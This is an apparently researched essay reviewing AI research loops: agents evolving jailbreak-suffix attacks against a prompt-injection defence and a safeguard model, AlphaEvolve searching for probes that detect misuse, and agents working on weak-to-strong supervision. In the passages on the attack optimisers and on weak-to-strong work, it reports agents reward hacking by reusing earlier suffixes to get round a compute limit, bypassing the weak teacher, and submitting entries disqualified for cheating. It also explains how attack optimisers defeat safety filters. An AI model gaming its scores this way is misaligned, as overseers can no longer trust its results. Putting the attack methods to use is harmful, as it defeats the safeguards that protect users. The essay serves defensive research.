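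Only the algorithm carried over to SecAlign, and the optimiser still had to search for new suffixes with full access to the model's internals. The result shows that an agent can improve an attack algorithm using small models and an artificial task, and that the improved algorithm can still work on a model ten times the size that was trained specifically to resist attack. It doesn't show that an attacker can prepare a suffix on an open model and use it on a closed one.

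The 100% success rate also depends on the test passing the optimiser's token numbers straight to the model. Panfilov and colleagues point out that some suffixes, once written out as text, may not turn back into the same tokens, so an attacker who can only plant text in a document would probably succeed less often. The suffixes against SecAlign were at least partly readable and often contained fragments resembling the instructions a human attacker would write. The ones against the safeguard model were mostly gibberish, so a filter for garbled text might catch many of them.

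An earlier version of the paper breaks down the results on held-out random sequences by model, and the gains are uneven. The table shows average losses, where lower is better. The agent never worked on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's 53rd version | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
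| Agent's 82nd version | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Best published method after tuning | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |

The agent's methods are far ahead on Qwen and Llama-3, and the Llama-3 result is more impressive because the agent never worked on that model. On Llama-2, they do no better than the original GCG from 2023, even though the agent ran more experiments on that model than on any other and wrote the 53rd version while working on it. Results vary widely between target sequences, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful. Still, an average over five models hides that the agent made no visible progress on Llama-2.

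Low loss on random sequences also did not always predict success against SecAlign. The agent's 63rd version had a slightly higher loss on those sequences than the best versions, but it did especially well against SecAlign. As with the safeguard model, the researchers needed to test many of the agent's methods, including some they would have skipped if they had chosen by loss alone.

### How much came from the library

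Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on earlier research by comparing two conditions. In one, the agent started with all 33 published methods and their results; in the other, it started with only GCG. Both conditions used random sequences on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Agent | Best loss with the full library | Best loss with GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

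The size of the losses suggests that they are per-token averages in natural logarithms. If so, a loss of 0.12 means the model gives each target token a probability of about 89% on average, and a loss of 2.12 means about 12%. Opus with the library would then be able to make the model produce most of a random sequence on demand, while Opus without it would be far from doing so.

Even in the GCG-only condition, the agents didn't have to invent everything, because they had internet access. Nobody told them to look for published methods, but Opus found one online called Probe Sampling, which uses a small model to screen candidates before the large model tests them. Opus downloaded a small version of Qwen to do the screening. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's hyperparameters and made little progress. It took about four and a half minutes per experiment in this condition, compared with 19 minutes when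 it had the library, perhaps because it had less to read and was trying simpler things.

The paper's most informative experiment compares the same agent on the same task with and without the human-built library of existing methods. The agent did far better with the library, and the weaker agent with it also did better than the stronger agent without it. For someone setting up a loop, collecting and coding the existing methods may therefore be worth more than switching to a better model, at least in a field with as many published methods as this one.

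Panfilov and colleagues also tried the loop with Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.1, from Z.ai. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did best, ahead of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1. The two best models independently arrived at the same central idea, which Panfilov and colleagues suspect is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it although better solutions exist further away. Different models may also reach the same idea because they start from the same library and draw on the same papers.

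GPT-5.5 did not reach the lowest loss, but it had the best idea. The suffix in this task was longer than the target, so in principle it could contain the target along with a request to repeat it, and only GPT-5.5 found this strategy.

### What the new methods consist of

Panfilov and colleagues traced which earlier method each new one came from and found, consistent with the library experiment, that most of the progress came from combining parts of published attacks and tuning their hyperparameters. The best method of the first run against the safeguard model combines MAC and TAO. MAC adds momentum to GCG, so the search also uses earlier gradients, and TAO changes how the search chooses which replacement tokens to test. In the second run, the agent started from a different published attack, MC-GCG, and added iterated local search, a heuristic. The two unconnected runs reached similar success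 rates with quite different algorithms, which suggests that many combinations were still unexplored.

The agent's changes to existing methods could be modest. One agent-written method from the random-token experiment combines a published attack called ADC, which searches with mixtures of tokens and runs several searches in parallel, with a gradient-scaling trick from a second paper. The agent's own modification was to sum the loss over the parallel searches instead of averaging it. This makes the gradient for each search larger, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

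The few new ideas were mostly ways to continue after a greedy search gets stuck, which eventually happens when it reaches a suffix that no single replacement improves. The agent wrote versions that detect when the loss has stopped falling, change part of the suffix at random and continue. Iterated local search repeats this process and keeps the best result. Optimisation specialists have used it for decades, so only its use in these attacks was new. In some other variants, the agent lowered the loss by cheating, for instance by reusing suffixes from earlier runs to get around the computing limit.

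Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the scaffold may explain the lack of original ideas. The agent is instructed to write a complete new optimiser, run the full benchmark and record the result. A human researcher would also look at where an attack fails, test partial ideas and gradually learn how the model reacts. The earlier version of the paper therefore calls the results a lower bound on what research agents can do. The development runs of Wen and colleagues also suggest that the scaffold is responsible, but Panfilov and colleagues haven't tried a looser one on this problem. The agents could think for as long as they liked between experiments, so a lack of time to reflect does not explain the lack of original ideas.

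The lack of new ideas matters less here than it would in some other fields. A defender wants to know whether a model can withstand the best available attack, and an attack that combines known techniques is just as dangerous as an original one. The 33 published methods evidently left a lot of room for improvement, probably because each research group had improved its own variant and nobody had tried most of the combinations.

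### Automated search as a minimum test for defences

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should have to be tested against attacks developed by a research loop. Security researchers have long held that defences need testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, because fixed benchmarks make defences look stronger than they are. Nasr and colleagues showed this for language models in 2025 by breaking a series of published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and the expert is often the inventor of the defence, who has little reason to try hard. A loop is cheaper and avoids this conflict of interest. A run with GPT-5.5 took 260 million tokens and, at 19 minutes per experiment, about 32 hours. Panfilov and colleagues ran all their agents on ordinary subscription accounts, although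 the experiments themselves needed a computing cluster.

The proposal is sensible, but the two experiments support it less well than they seem to. According to the revised figures, much simpler tests would already have shown that neither target model was robust. I-GCG, a published method that needs no agent, got 47.5% of the harmful queries past the safeguard model, and ordinary tuning brought an attack on SecAlign to an 82% success rate. The case for a loop would be stronger if a defence withstood all the published attacks but failed against the agent's. The safeguard model came close to this in the first version, where existing methods had success rates of at most 10% and the agent's had 40%, but it no longer does in the revision.

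The SecAlign experiment also differs from the procedure that Panfilov and colleagues recommend, which is to use the loop to look for weaknesses in one particular defence. The agent developed its attack on SecAlign without using SecAlign. A loop aimed directly at a defence may find more, though in this case the attack left no room for improvement.

A failed test would be more informative than a passed one. If a loop breaks a defence, the defence is breakable however the agent found the attack, but a defence could survive simply because the agent was weak. GPT-5.5 with only GCG in its library reached a loss of 6.03 on a task where Opus with the full library reached 0.12, so developers whose model withstood the first would learn almost nothing about whether it could withstand the second. A usable standard would have to name the agent, the library, the computing budget and the number of runs,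 and somebody would have to update it as new models come out. Otherwise a developer could choose an agent unlikely to break a defence and then truthfully report that the defence had survived automated search.

A defence that survived the optimisers in *Claudini* would also have been tested against only one kind of attack, in which a suffix of fixed length forces a fixed output. Other attacks on language models use conversation, persuasion, or a harmful request spread over several innocent ones. Some defences only limit what a model can do after someone has hijacked it, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments. A low loss on a forced output is weak evidence about whether such a limit holds.

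The white-box assumption, by contrast, could make the test too strict. Most attackers of a commercial model can't compute gradients through it, so a company that keeps its model secret might reasonably object that it doesn't face white-box attacks. But developers can run white-box tests on their own models, and a defence that survives an attacker with full access should also survive the same kind of attack from someone with less. The model's weights may also leak. Still, a defence that fails only against white-box attacks can be worth having. It would make more sense to require the test for open-weight models, where every attacker has white-box access, and to treat it as one piece of evidence for closed models. A loop could also develop attacks on closed models without gradients, using a different score such as how often the target complies.

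The earlier version of the paper similarly says that people who publish a new attack should compare it with existing attacks that have had the same amount of tuning, because otherwise the new one may win only through better settings. This is easier to accept than the rule for defences, since it requires only a fair comparison. Panfilov and colleagues also suggest turning some benchmarks into research environments. On most benchmarks, agents that try to raise their score only make the benchmark less useful, but in this field they produce new attack methods that other researchers can use.

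### Help for attackers

Panfilov and colleagues have published all the attacks the agents found, together with the evaluation code. Operators of open-weight filters are the most exposed. An attacker can download GPT-OSS-Safeguard, search for a working suffix on a private copy for as long as necessary, and send it to a service that runs the same model. The operator sees only the final attempt. This was already possible with I-GCG, but a method that succeeds on 80% of queries instead of 47.5% saves the attacker much effort. Operators who change the filter's weights or combine it with a second filter would make the private copy less useful, though the results on SecAlign suggest that they shouldn't rely on extra training alone.

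However, most of the components were public. An attacker with a coding agent, the published papers and enough computing power could probably build something similar, and withholding the code would mainly have hurt researchers who want to test their defences. The research loop is harder to contain than any of the algorithms it produced, because it is little more than a page of instructions, a scoring program and a library of other people's methods.

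Developers have an advantage over attackers because they can run the same loop before they release a model. But the loop only finds weaknesses, and developers still have to repair them without making the model refuse harmless requests. They then have to run the loop again, because a repair that stops one algorithm may not work against the next.

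## Searching for misuse detectors at Google DeepMind

Training alone doesn't reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, so developers add detectors that flag dangerous prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues described building detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. They designed some themselves and searched for others with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for automated program search. The best detector from the search did about as well as the best human-designed ones.

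### Reading a model's activations

One possible detector is a second language model that judges every prompt, like the safeguard model in *Claudini*. If the second model is as capable as the first, this can double the cost of each answer. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that estimates whether a prompt is harmful from the first model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for every token at every layer. The model already computes these to process the prompt, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model detector.

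The simplest kind is a linear probe. If xⱼ is the list of activations for the j-th of n tokens and w is a list of learned weights, the probe's output is the average

f = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

Training adjusts w until f is high for labelled attacks and low for harmless prompts. The system then flags any prompt whose f is above a chosen threshold.

### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

Probes often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, especially in length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a short harmful request among repositories of ordinary code. Kramár and colleagues built test prompts this way, and the linear probe missed 99% of the attacks.

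Averaging over all the tokens can hide a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose the 50 tokens of an attack each contribute +10, and the other 899,950 tokens in the prompt each contribute −0.1. The average is still about −0.1, as it would be without the attack.

Training on long prompts largely solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

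The researchers started with the attention probe, an existing design that learns to give some tokens more weight in the average than others. It still missed 88% of the long attacks. Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with maxima. It has several "heads", each of which scores tokens in its own way, and adds up the highest score from each head. Harmless tokens can no longer dilute the scores of a few harmful ones, but a very long prompt gives harmless tokens many chances to score high by accident. One version with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

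For most later experiments, they chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. This makes a single odd token matter less, while a short attack can still fill a window.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a general tool for problems in which a program can score the answer. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

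The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps, with many copies running at once:

1. Choose a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background material.
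3. Ask a language model for an edit, which names the lines to replace and gives the new ones.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a new program.
5. Run the evaluation function on the new program.
6. Store the program and its scores in the database.

Selection happens in the first step, because high-scoring programs are more likely to become parents. To preserve variety, the database also borrows from two older methods in evolutionary computing. MAP-Elites sorts programs into types and keeps the best of each, and island models let several populations develop mostly apart. A mediocre program in AlphaEvolve can therefore survive and lead to a better one several edits later, whereas Karpathy's loop keeps only one current version.

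To save compute, the user can set up easy tests that a program must pass before the more compute-intensive ones. Novikov and colleagues also used two language models, a fast one to produce many edits and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model calls where FunSearch needed millions. The evolved program can itself be a search method, as it usually was in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Users can then run it without the language model, using little compute, as they can with the attack optimisers in *Claudini*.

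Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent, but the language model inside it only writes edits. Fixed software selects the earlier programs to show the model, runs the code and stores the results.

### The search for a better probe

Kramár and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from an ordinary attention probe, and a single large run produced and tested about 2,500 designs. Each probe was trained only on short prompts, but its score also included errors on long ones. This was sensible because testing a probe on long prompts takes much less compute than training it on them.

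The score was the largest of several weighted error rates, and lower was better. False alarms on ordinary short prompts had a weight of 200, false alarms on long prompts 40, false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 6.7, and missed attacks 4. Flagging 1% of ordinary short prompts therefore counted as much as missing half of the attacks. The weights are so lopsided because attacks are very rare in real traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate would mean that most flagged users were innocent. (The main text of the paper says the score left out false alarms on long prompts, which contradicts the appendix.)

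Early in the run, AlphaEvolve found MultiMax, which the researchers had also found, and added a learned weight for each head. The final design, which is more complicated, multiplies each token's values by learned gates, which can shrink the unimportant ones, and then uses both the highest and the lowest value in the prompt. Two penalties restrain the probe's weights during training.

A probe's accuracy depends on the random seed used in training, and the researchers believe that much of the early improvement in the score came from favourable seeds. They reduced the problem by training each design with several seeds. Late in the run, comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators" began to appear in the code, probably because one of the researchers' prompts had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

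The researchers also used AlphaEvolve for automated red teaming, in which a language model writes disguised attacks to test the detectors.

### How the probes compared

For the final comparison, Kramár and colleagues retrained AlphaEvolve's designs on the same data as their own designs. They trained each design with 100 random seeds and tested the version that did best on validation data. The overall error in the table is a weighted average over nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary prompts.

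| Detector | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed jailbreaks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Ten-token window, tested with the MultiMax rule | 1.9% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 2.53% |
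| Ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 1.1% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 2.87% |
| Attention probe, AlphaEvolve's starting point | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |

AlphaEvolve's final probe and the human-designed window probe are effectively tied. When the researchers resampled the training seeds, the window probe won 51% of the time, and both probes individually beat the original attention probe in more than 95% of the samples. They also cost practically the same to run.

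The paper gives missed attacks a weight of 5 in the overall error, but its published figures match only a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, both probes would have an error of about 4.2%, so they would still be tied.

The two probes have similar averages but different weaknesses. AlphaEvolve's probe raised fewer false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, but it missed 11.3% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for both the window probe and the attention probe that AlphaEvolve started from. The search score didn't include jailbreaks, so AlphaEvolve's changes could make the probe worse at detecting them without lowering the score, which is probably what happened. People who run such a search need to include everything they want to preserve in the score, or at least keep measuring it.

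The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. AlphaEvolve's designs were scored partly on long prompts, so the long-prompt tests were not fully held out for them. Kramár and colleagues argue that this made little difference because the designs also did well with another model, Gemma 2 9B, on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news. That is weak evidence, since the test data in those datasets resembled the training data and the plain attention probe did equally well. The human design had an advantage too, because the researchers chose the window probe from seven of their own variants after seeing the test results.

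They also describe their probes as better than language models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) both had lower errors than any probe trained only on short prompts. The probes' advantage is that they cost less to run. In the best arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, or 3% according to an appendix. This combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide.

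The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but none of these designs is robust. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods barely reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. Harmless variation, such as typos, can also cause problems. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply changes the activations at the misspelled word and that the effect fades over the following words. AlphaEvolve's score included no test for typos, so there is little reason to expect its probes to handle them especially well.

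### Scores and logs

People did most of the diagnosis in this project. They would run a small search, check measures that AlphaEvolve wasn't optimising, work out why those lagged behind the score, fix the setup and start a larger run. Kramár and colleagues say this created a large overhead. Automated search therefore saved less work than one might expect from the 2,500 designs.

A coding agent could take over some of that work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the outcome of a test from diagnostic evidence, such as logs and error messages, that helps locate the fault. Evolutionary search relies mainly on outcomes. AlphaEvolve can also include a program's output in the next prompt, but its language model can't run further tests to find out why the program failed. In the probe search, the score was a single number representing the worst of several errors. An agent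 with access to the individual results could list the missed attacks, notice that nearly all were long, and check whether the average was hiding them.

Without such diagnosis, a search may waste many of its attempts. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs. The most common edits tuned hyperparameters, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. On mathematical tasks, the researchers took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numbers with a classical optimiser. With only 24 evaluations, this matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases.

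Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the language model what it has already deleted. An agent that keeps notes would have this information but might not use it, as LLAMBO failed to learn from its record of crashes.

Robotics offers more direct evidence on diagnosis. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system in which a language model explains why a robot failed before it plans a correction. Without the explanation, the success rate on one type of failure fell from 79% to 42%. In another experiment, the success rate was 11% with a long report on the robot's state and 19% with a much shorter report that gave only the outcome. More evidence helps only if it is relevant to the fault and the model can interpret it.

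Evolutionary search has the advantage of pursuing many lines of work at once, while an agent that trusts a wrong diagnosis may spend days on it. It also suits problems where experiments are quick. Kramár and colleagues stored the activations on disk so that they could train and test new probes without running Gemini again, which made thousands of attempts practical. When each experiment takes hours, it is more important to learn as much as possible from each failure.

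AlphaEvolve is also a poor fit for problems that need outside knowledge or changes across several files, according to *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), which adds literature research to the search. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) puts persistent agents that design and run their own experiments inside an evolutionary search. Kramár and colleagues didn't try an agent that reads logs on the probe problem, so their study doesn't show which approach finds better detectors. Wen and colleagues, who gave their agents much more freedom, also discuss evolutionary search, but for a different problem.

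## Training a strong model from a weak model's labels

Wen and colleagues asked their agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This setup represents the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers now train chat models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If a model writes programs or proofs that nobody can properly check, some of those judgements will be wrong, and a model that learns them faithfully will learn the mistakes too. Researchers can't easily study this with human supervisors, because measuring the damage requires correct answers that the supervisors don't have. Instead, they have a small language model label the training data and a large one learn from those labels, and they keep the correct answers to themselves.

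Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the performance gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs to tell good answers from bad ones. The labels mainly have to show it which distinction to draw, and labels that are right more often than not can do that.

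The results were much worse when GPT-4 had to learn which of two chat answers people prefer. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, says the technique "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Wen and colleagues chose a task of this harder kind. Another reason for them to study the problem, Anthropic suggests, was that if agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train automated researchers to judge work that no program can score.

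### Performance gap recovered

The score in these experiments is performance gap recovered, or PGR. The research group EleutherAI, which has also worked on the problem, writes it as

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on the same test. The student is the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that performed as well as the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

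In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one at 58%, below its teacher, has a PGR of −0.1.

A student with a PGR near 1 can still make many mistakes, and the student at 79.4% gets about a fifth of the questions wrong. The measure also magnifies noise when the gap is small. With a gap of 20 points, one extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR, but with a gap of 5 points it adds 0.2.

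Calculating PGR requires the correct answers. The agents received a score based on those answers after every attempt, but people supervising a system more capable than themselves would have no such score and would have to trust a method that had worked on small models. How well the agents' methods work on new tasks and models therefore matters more than their scores on the task used to develop them.

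### Nine agents and two small models

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Wen and colleagues picked this pair because the gap between the models was large, the teacher did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours.

The researchers built three tasks, each a choice between two options: which of two chat answers is better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The agents worked on the chat task. On the other two, they found ways to get the right answers without using the weak teacher, one of several kinds of reward hacking in the study. The researchers therefore used those tasks only to test finished methods. The chat score covered questions like those in the training data and others from two collections, RM-Bench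 and RewardBench 2, which made it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting one dataset.

Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, functions for training and running models, and the code of the human baselines. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store. They sent their predictions to the remote scoring server, which returned a PGR for each submission.

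Within five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The best human-tuned method had reached 0.23. The whole run cost about $18,000.

The agents never saw the labels of the chat test set, which Wen and colleagues call held-out, but they could submit without limit and keep whatever scored best. The researchers acknowledge that this made it in effect a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody has scored that method on chat questions that were not used in the search.

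### What the people did

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the strong model on all the weak model's labels. Another uses only the labels the weak model is confident about. Unsupervised elicitation relies on the strong model's own judgements. In critic training, the strong model learns to write critiques that help the weak model judge. The researchers also tested the strong model without any training, using a prompt that Anthropic had already refined for its own base models.

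So the people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the people's code. *Takes on automating alignment*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also objects that people might have won if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but the main advantage of a loop is that it can run many experiments. If the two authors worked eight hours a day for the week, they put in 112 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid researchers, the two authors' time would have cost about $17,000 before computing. The agents worked about seven times as many hours for $18,000, including computing.

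The baseline also looks weak compared with the simpler methods the agents found. The table lists the five methods Wen and colleagues describe in detail, which do not include the one that scored 0.97.

| Method | PGR | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Find the strong model's own sense of which answer is better, then make its judgements confident and consistent |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and train on corrected labels |
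| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Train on the half of the labels that best fit how the strong model represents the examples |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Train first on the labels the teacher is confident about, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Soften the labels of examples from which the strong model learns little |
| Best human-tuned baseline | 0.23 | One of the existing methods |

MDL Curriculum needs only the teacher's confidence, which one of the human baselines also used. It trains for two passes on the more confident half of the data, then for three passes on all of it at half the learning rate. The change is small, but the method's PGR is three times that of the best baseline. The order of the data may matter a great deal here. A week may also have been too short to get the best out of the old methods, and a person with another week might well have tried something like this curriculum.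 Repeated submissions may also have inflated the agents' scores.

### Estimating when the teacher is wrong

EM Posterior is the easiest of the stronger methods to understand, and the one the researchers later tried on Claude Sonnet 4. It assumes that the teacher's labels are more reliable on some examples than on others. For the chat task, it works as follows.

1. Show the untrained strong model each pair of answers, A and B, and record how much more probable it finds "A" than "B". Repeat this with several prompt wordings and with the answers in both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six of these margins per pair.
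2. Turn the margins into a first estimate, the prior, of the probability that A is better.
3. Describe each pair by four numbers: how confident the teacher was, the average margin, how much the margins varied, and whether they agreed with the teacher's label.
4. Fit a model that predicts from these four numbers how often the teacher chooses A when A is better, and how often it chooses A when B is better. The fit needs no correct labels. It looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
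5. Combine the prior with the error rates by Bayes' rule to get a corrected probability for each pair. Then sharpen the confident probabilities and soften the uncertain ones.
6. Train the student on the corrected probabilities.
7. Put the trained student's predictions in place of the untrained model's, estimate the teacher's error rates again and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strong model puts the probability that A is better at 80%, but the teacher has chosen B. On pairs of this kind, the fitted model estimates that the teacher chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

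(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The student therefore learns that A is probably better, even though the teacher chose B. If the teacher were more reliable on such pairs, choosing B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the probability that A is better would be about 0.31, and the student would learn the teacher's choice.

The name comes from expectation–maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden facts and the quantities that depend on them. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s to estimate how often individual judges make mistakes. As with the attack algorithms in *Claudini*, the agent mostly combined known parts for a new purpose.

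The method works if the weak and strong models make different mistakes. When both make the same mistake, their agreement makes the wrong label look trustworthy, and a second round of estimation will not reveal the error.

The method at the top of the table depends even more on the strong model and takes little more than a starting point from the teacher. It uses Contrastive Consistency Search (CCS) to find, without any labels, a direction in the strong model's activations that separates better answers from worse ones. CCS doesn't determine which end of that direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. After a short round of training, the method makes small random changes to the model's weights and moves towards those that make its judgements more confident and less dependent on the order of the two answers. It repeats the whole process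 with 16 random seeds and combines the results.

This is a sensible way to use a capable model that hasn't been trained for the task, but it limits what we can conclude from the results about supervising a system that people have reason to distrust. If such a system had learned the wrong preferences, a method that overrides people's labels whenever the system confidently disagrees would reinforce those preferences. Experiments on a small Qwen model that merely hasn't learned the task yet can't show whether this would happen.

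Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail. Overlap Density struck them as alien. It keeps an example's label if, among other things, the most similar examples in the strong model's representation carry the same label. Still, the researchers could follow every method, and understanding and checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have. Code length and complexity rose with the PGR early in the run. The PGR kept rising after that, but code length and complexity levelled off, partly because the agents tested which components mattered and removed the rest.

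### What made the search work

People helped most during the run by giving each agent a different starting direction. These directions were deliberately short and vague. One agent began with tools for looking inside models, and another with reweighting the training data. Another direction was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 454*). A second team of nine agents without such directions improved more slowly and reached almost three times the human baseline, which implies a score somewhat below 0.7.

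More detailed guidance made things worse. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted compute by continuing after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction. A fixed workflow had a similar effect in the same runs.

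The researchers also tried three ways of sharing findings. In one, agents searched a database by keyword. In another, they sent questions to a search tool that could explore the database for them, but in practice the questions also looked like keywords. Copying every finding into each agent's sandbox worked best. There, the agent could browse and come across results it wouldn't have known to look for. Chen and colleagues later removed the forum from one run on sycophancy. The best method then closed 17.1% of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each condition had only one run, so the difference could be chance.

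Wen and colleagues also considered using evolutionary search, as AlphaEvolve does, to choose what to try next, but they prefer to leave the choice to an agent that reads the training logs. If the gradients have become enormous, for instance, the agent can lower the learning rate and try again instead of abandoning the direction. The researchers acknowledge that evolutionary search is good at maintaining variety. Their own agents were poor at this and needed the assigned directions to keep their attempts varied.

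### Why the agents converged

Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, chiefly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. To measure it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function. At each point in the run they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were working on:

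H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on self-training, H is 0 bits. If six work on self-training and three on data filtering, H is 0.92 bits, and if each agent works on a different family, H is 3.17 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions but stayed high in the team with them.

Much of the convergence probably comes from the model itself, because the ideas that Claude wrote in advance were already heavily skewed towards self-training, before there were any results to copy. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. The shared forum may also contribute, since nine agents that read about the same early success may all build on it. Nine copies of one model were trained on the same papers and tend to favour the same ideas, so running more copies adds less variety than hiring more people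 would.

Whether variety produces better methods is less clear. Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues revisited the question in August 2026, with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and ten different alignment problems, and found no correlation between the variety of ideas and the score. Scores kept rising even as the agents converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help.

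The two findings may be compatible. Sycophancy has a well-known published remedy, so agents lose little if they all adopt it, while the published methods for weak-to-strong supervision had barely worked on the chat task and the agents had to look elsewhere. The guidance also differed. Chen and colleagues gave each agent one specific idea to implement faithfully before trying others, which resembles the detailed guidance that had failed in April more than the vague directions that had worked. Nobody has yet repeated the April comparison with several teams, which would be the simplest way to find out whether vague directions help as much as they seem to.

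People chose the problem for the research, built the three tasks, removed patterns that would have given away the answers, disqualified entries that relied on cheating, and chose the directions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers only the last of these a meaningful role, which underrates the rest. Choosing the directions may have been the easiest part to automate, since each was only a few words long.

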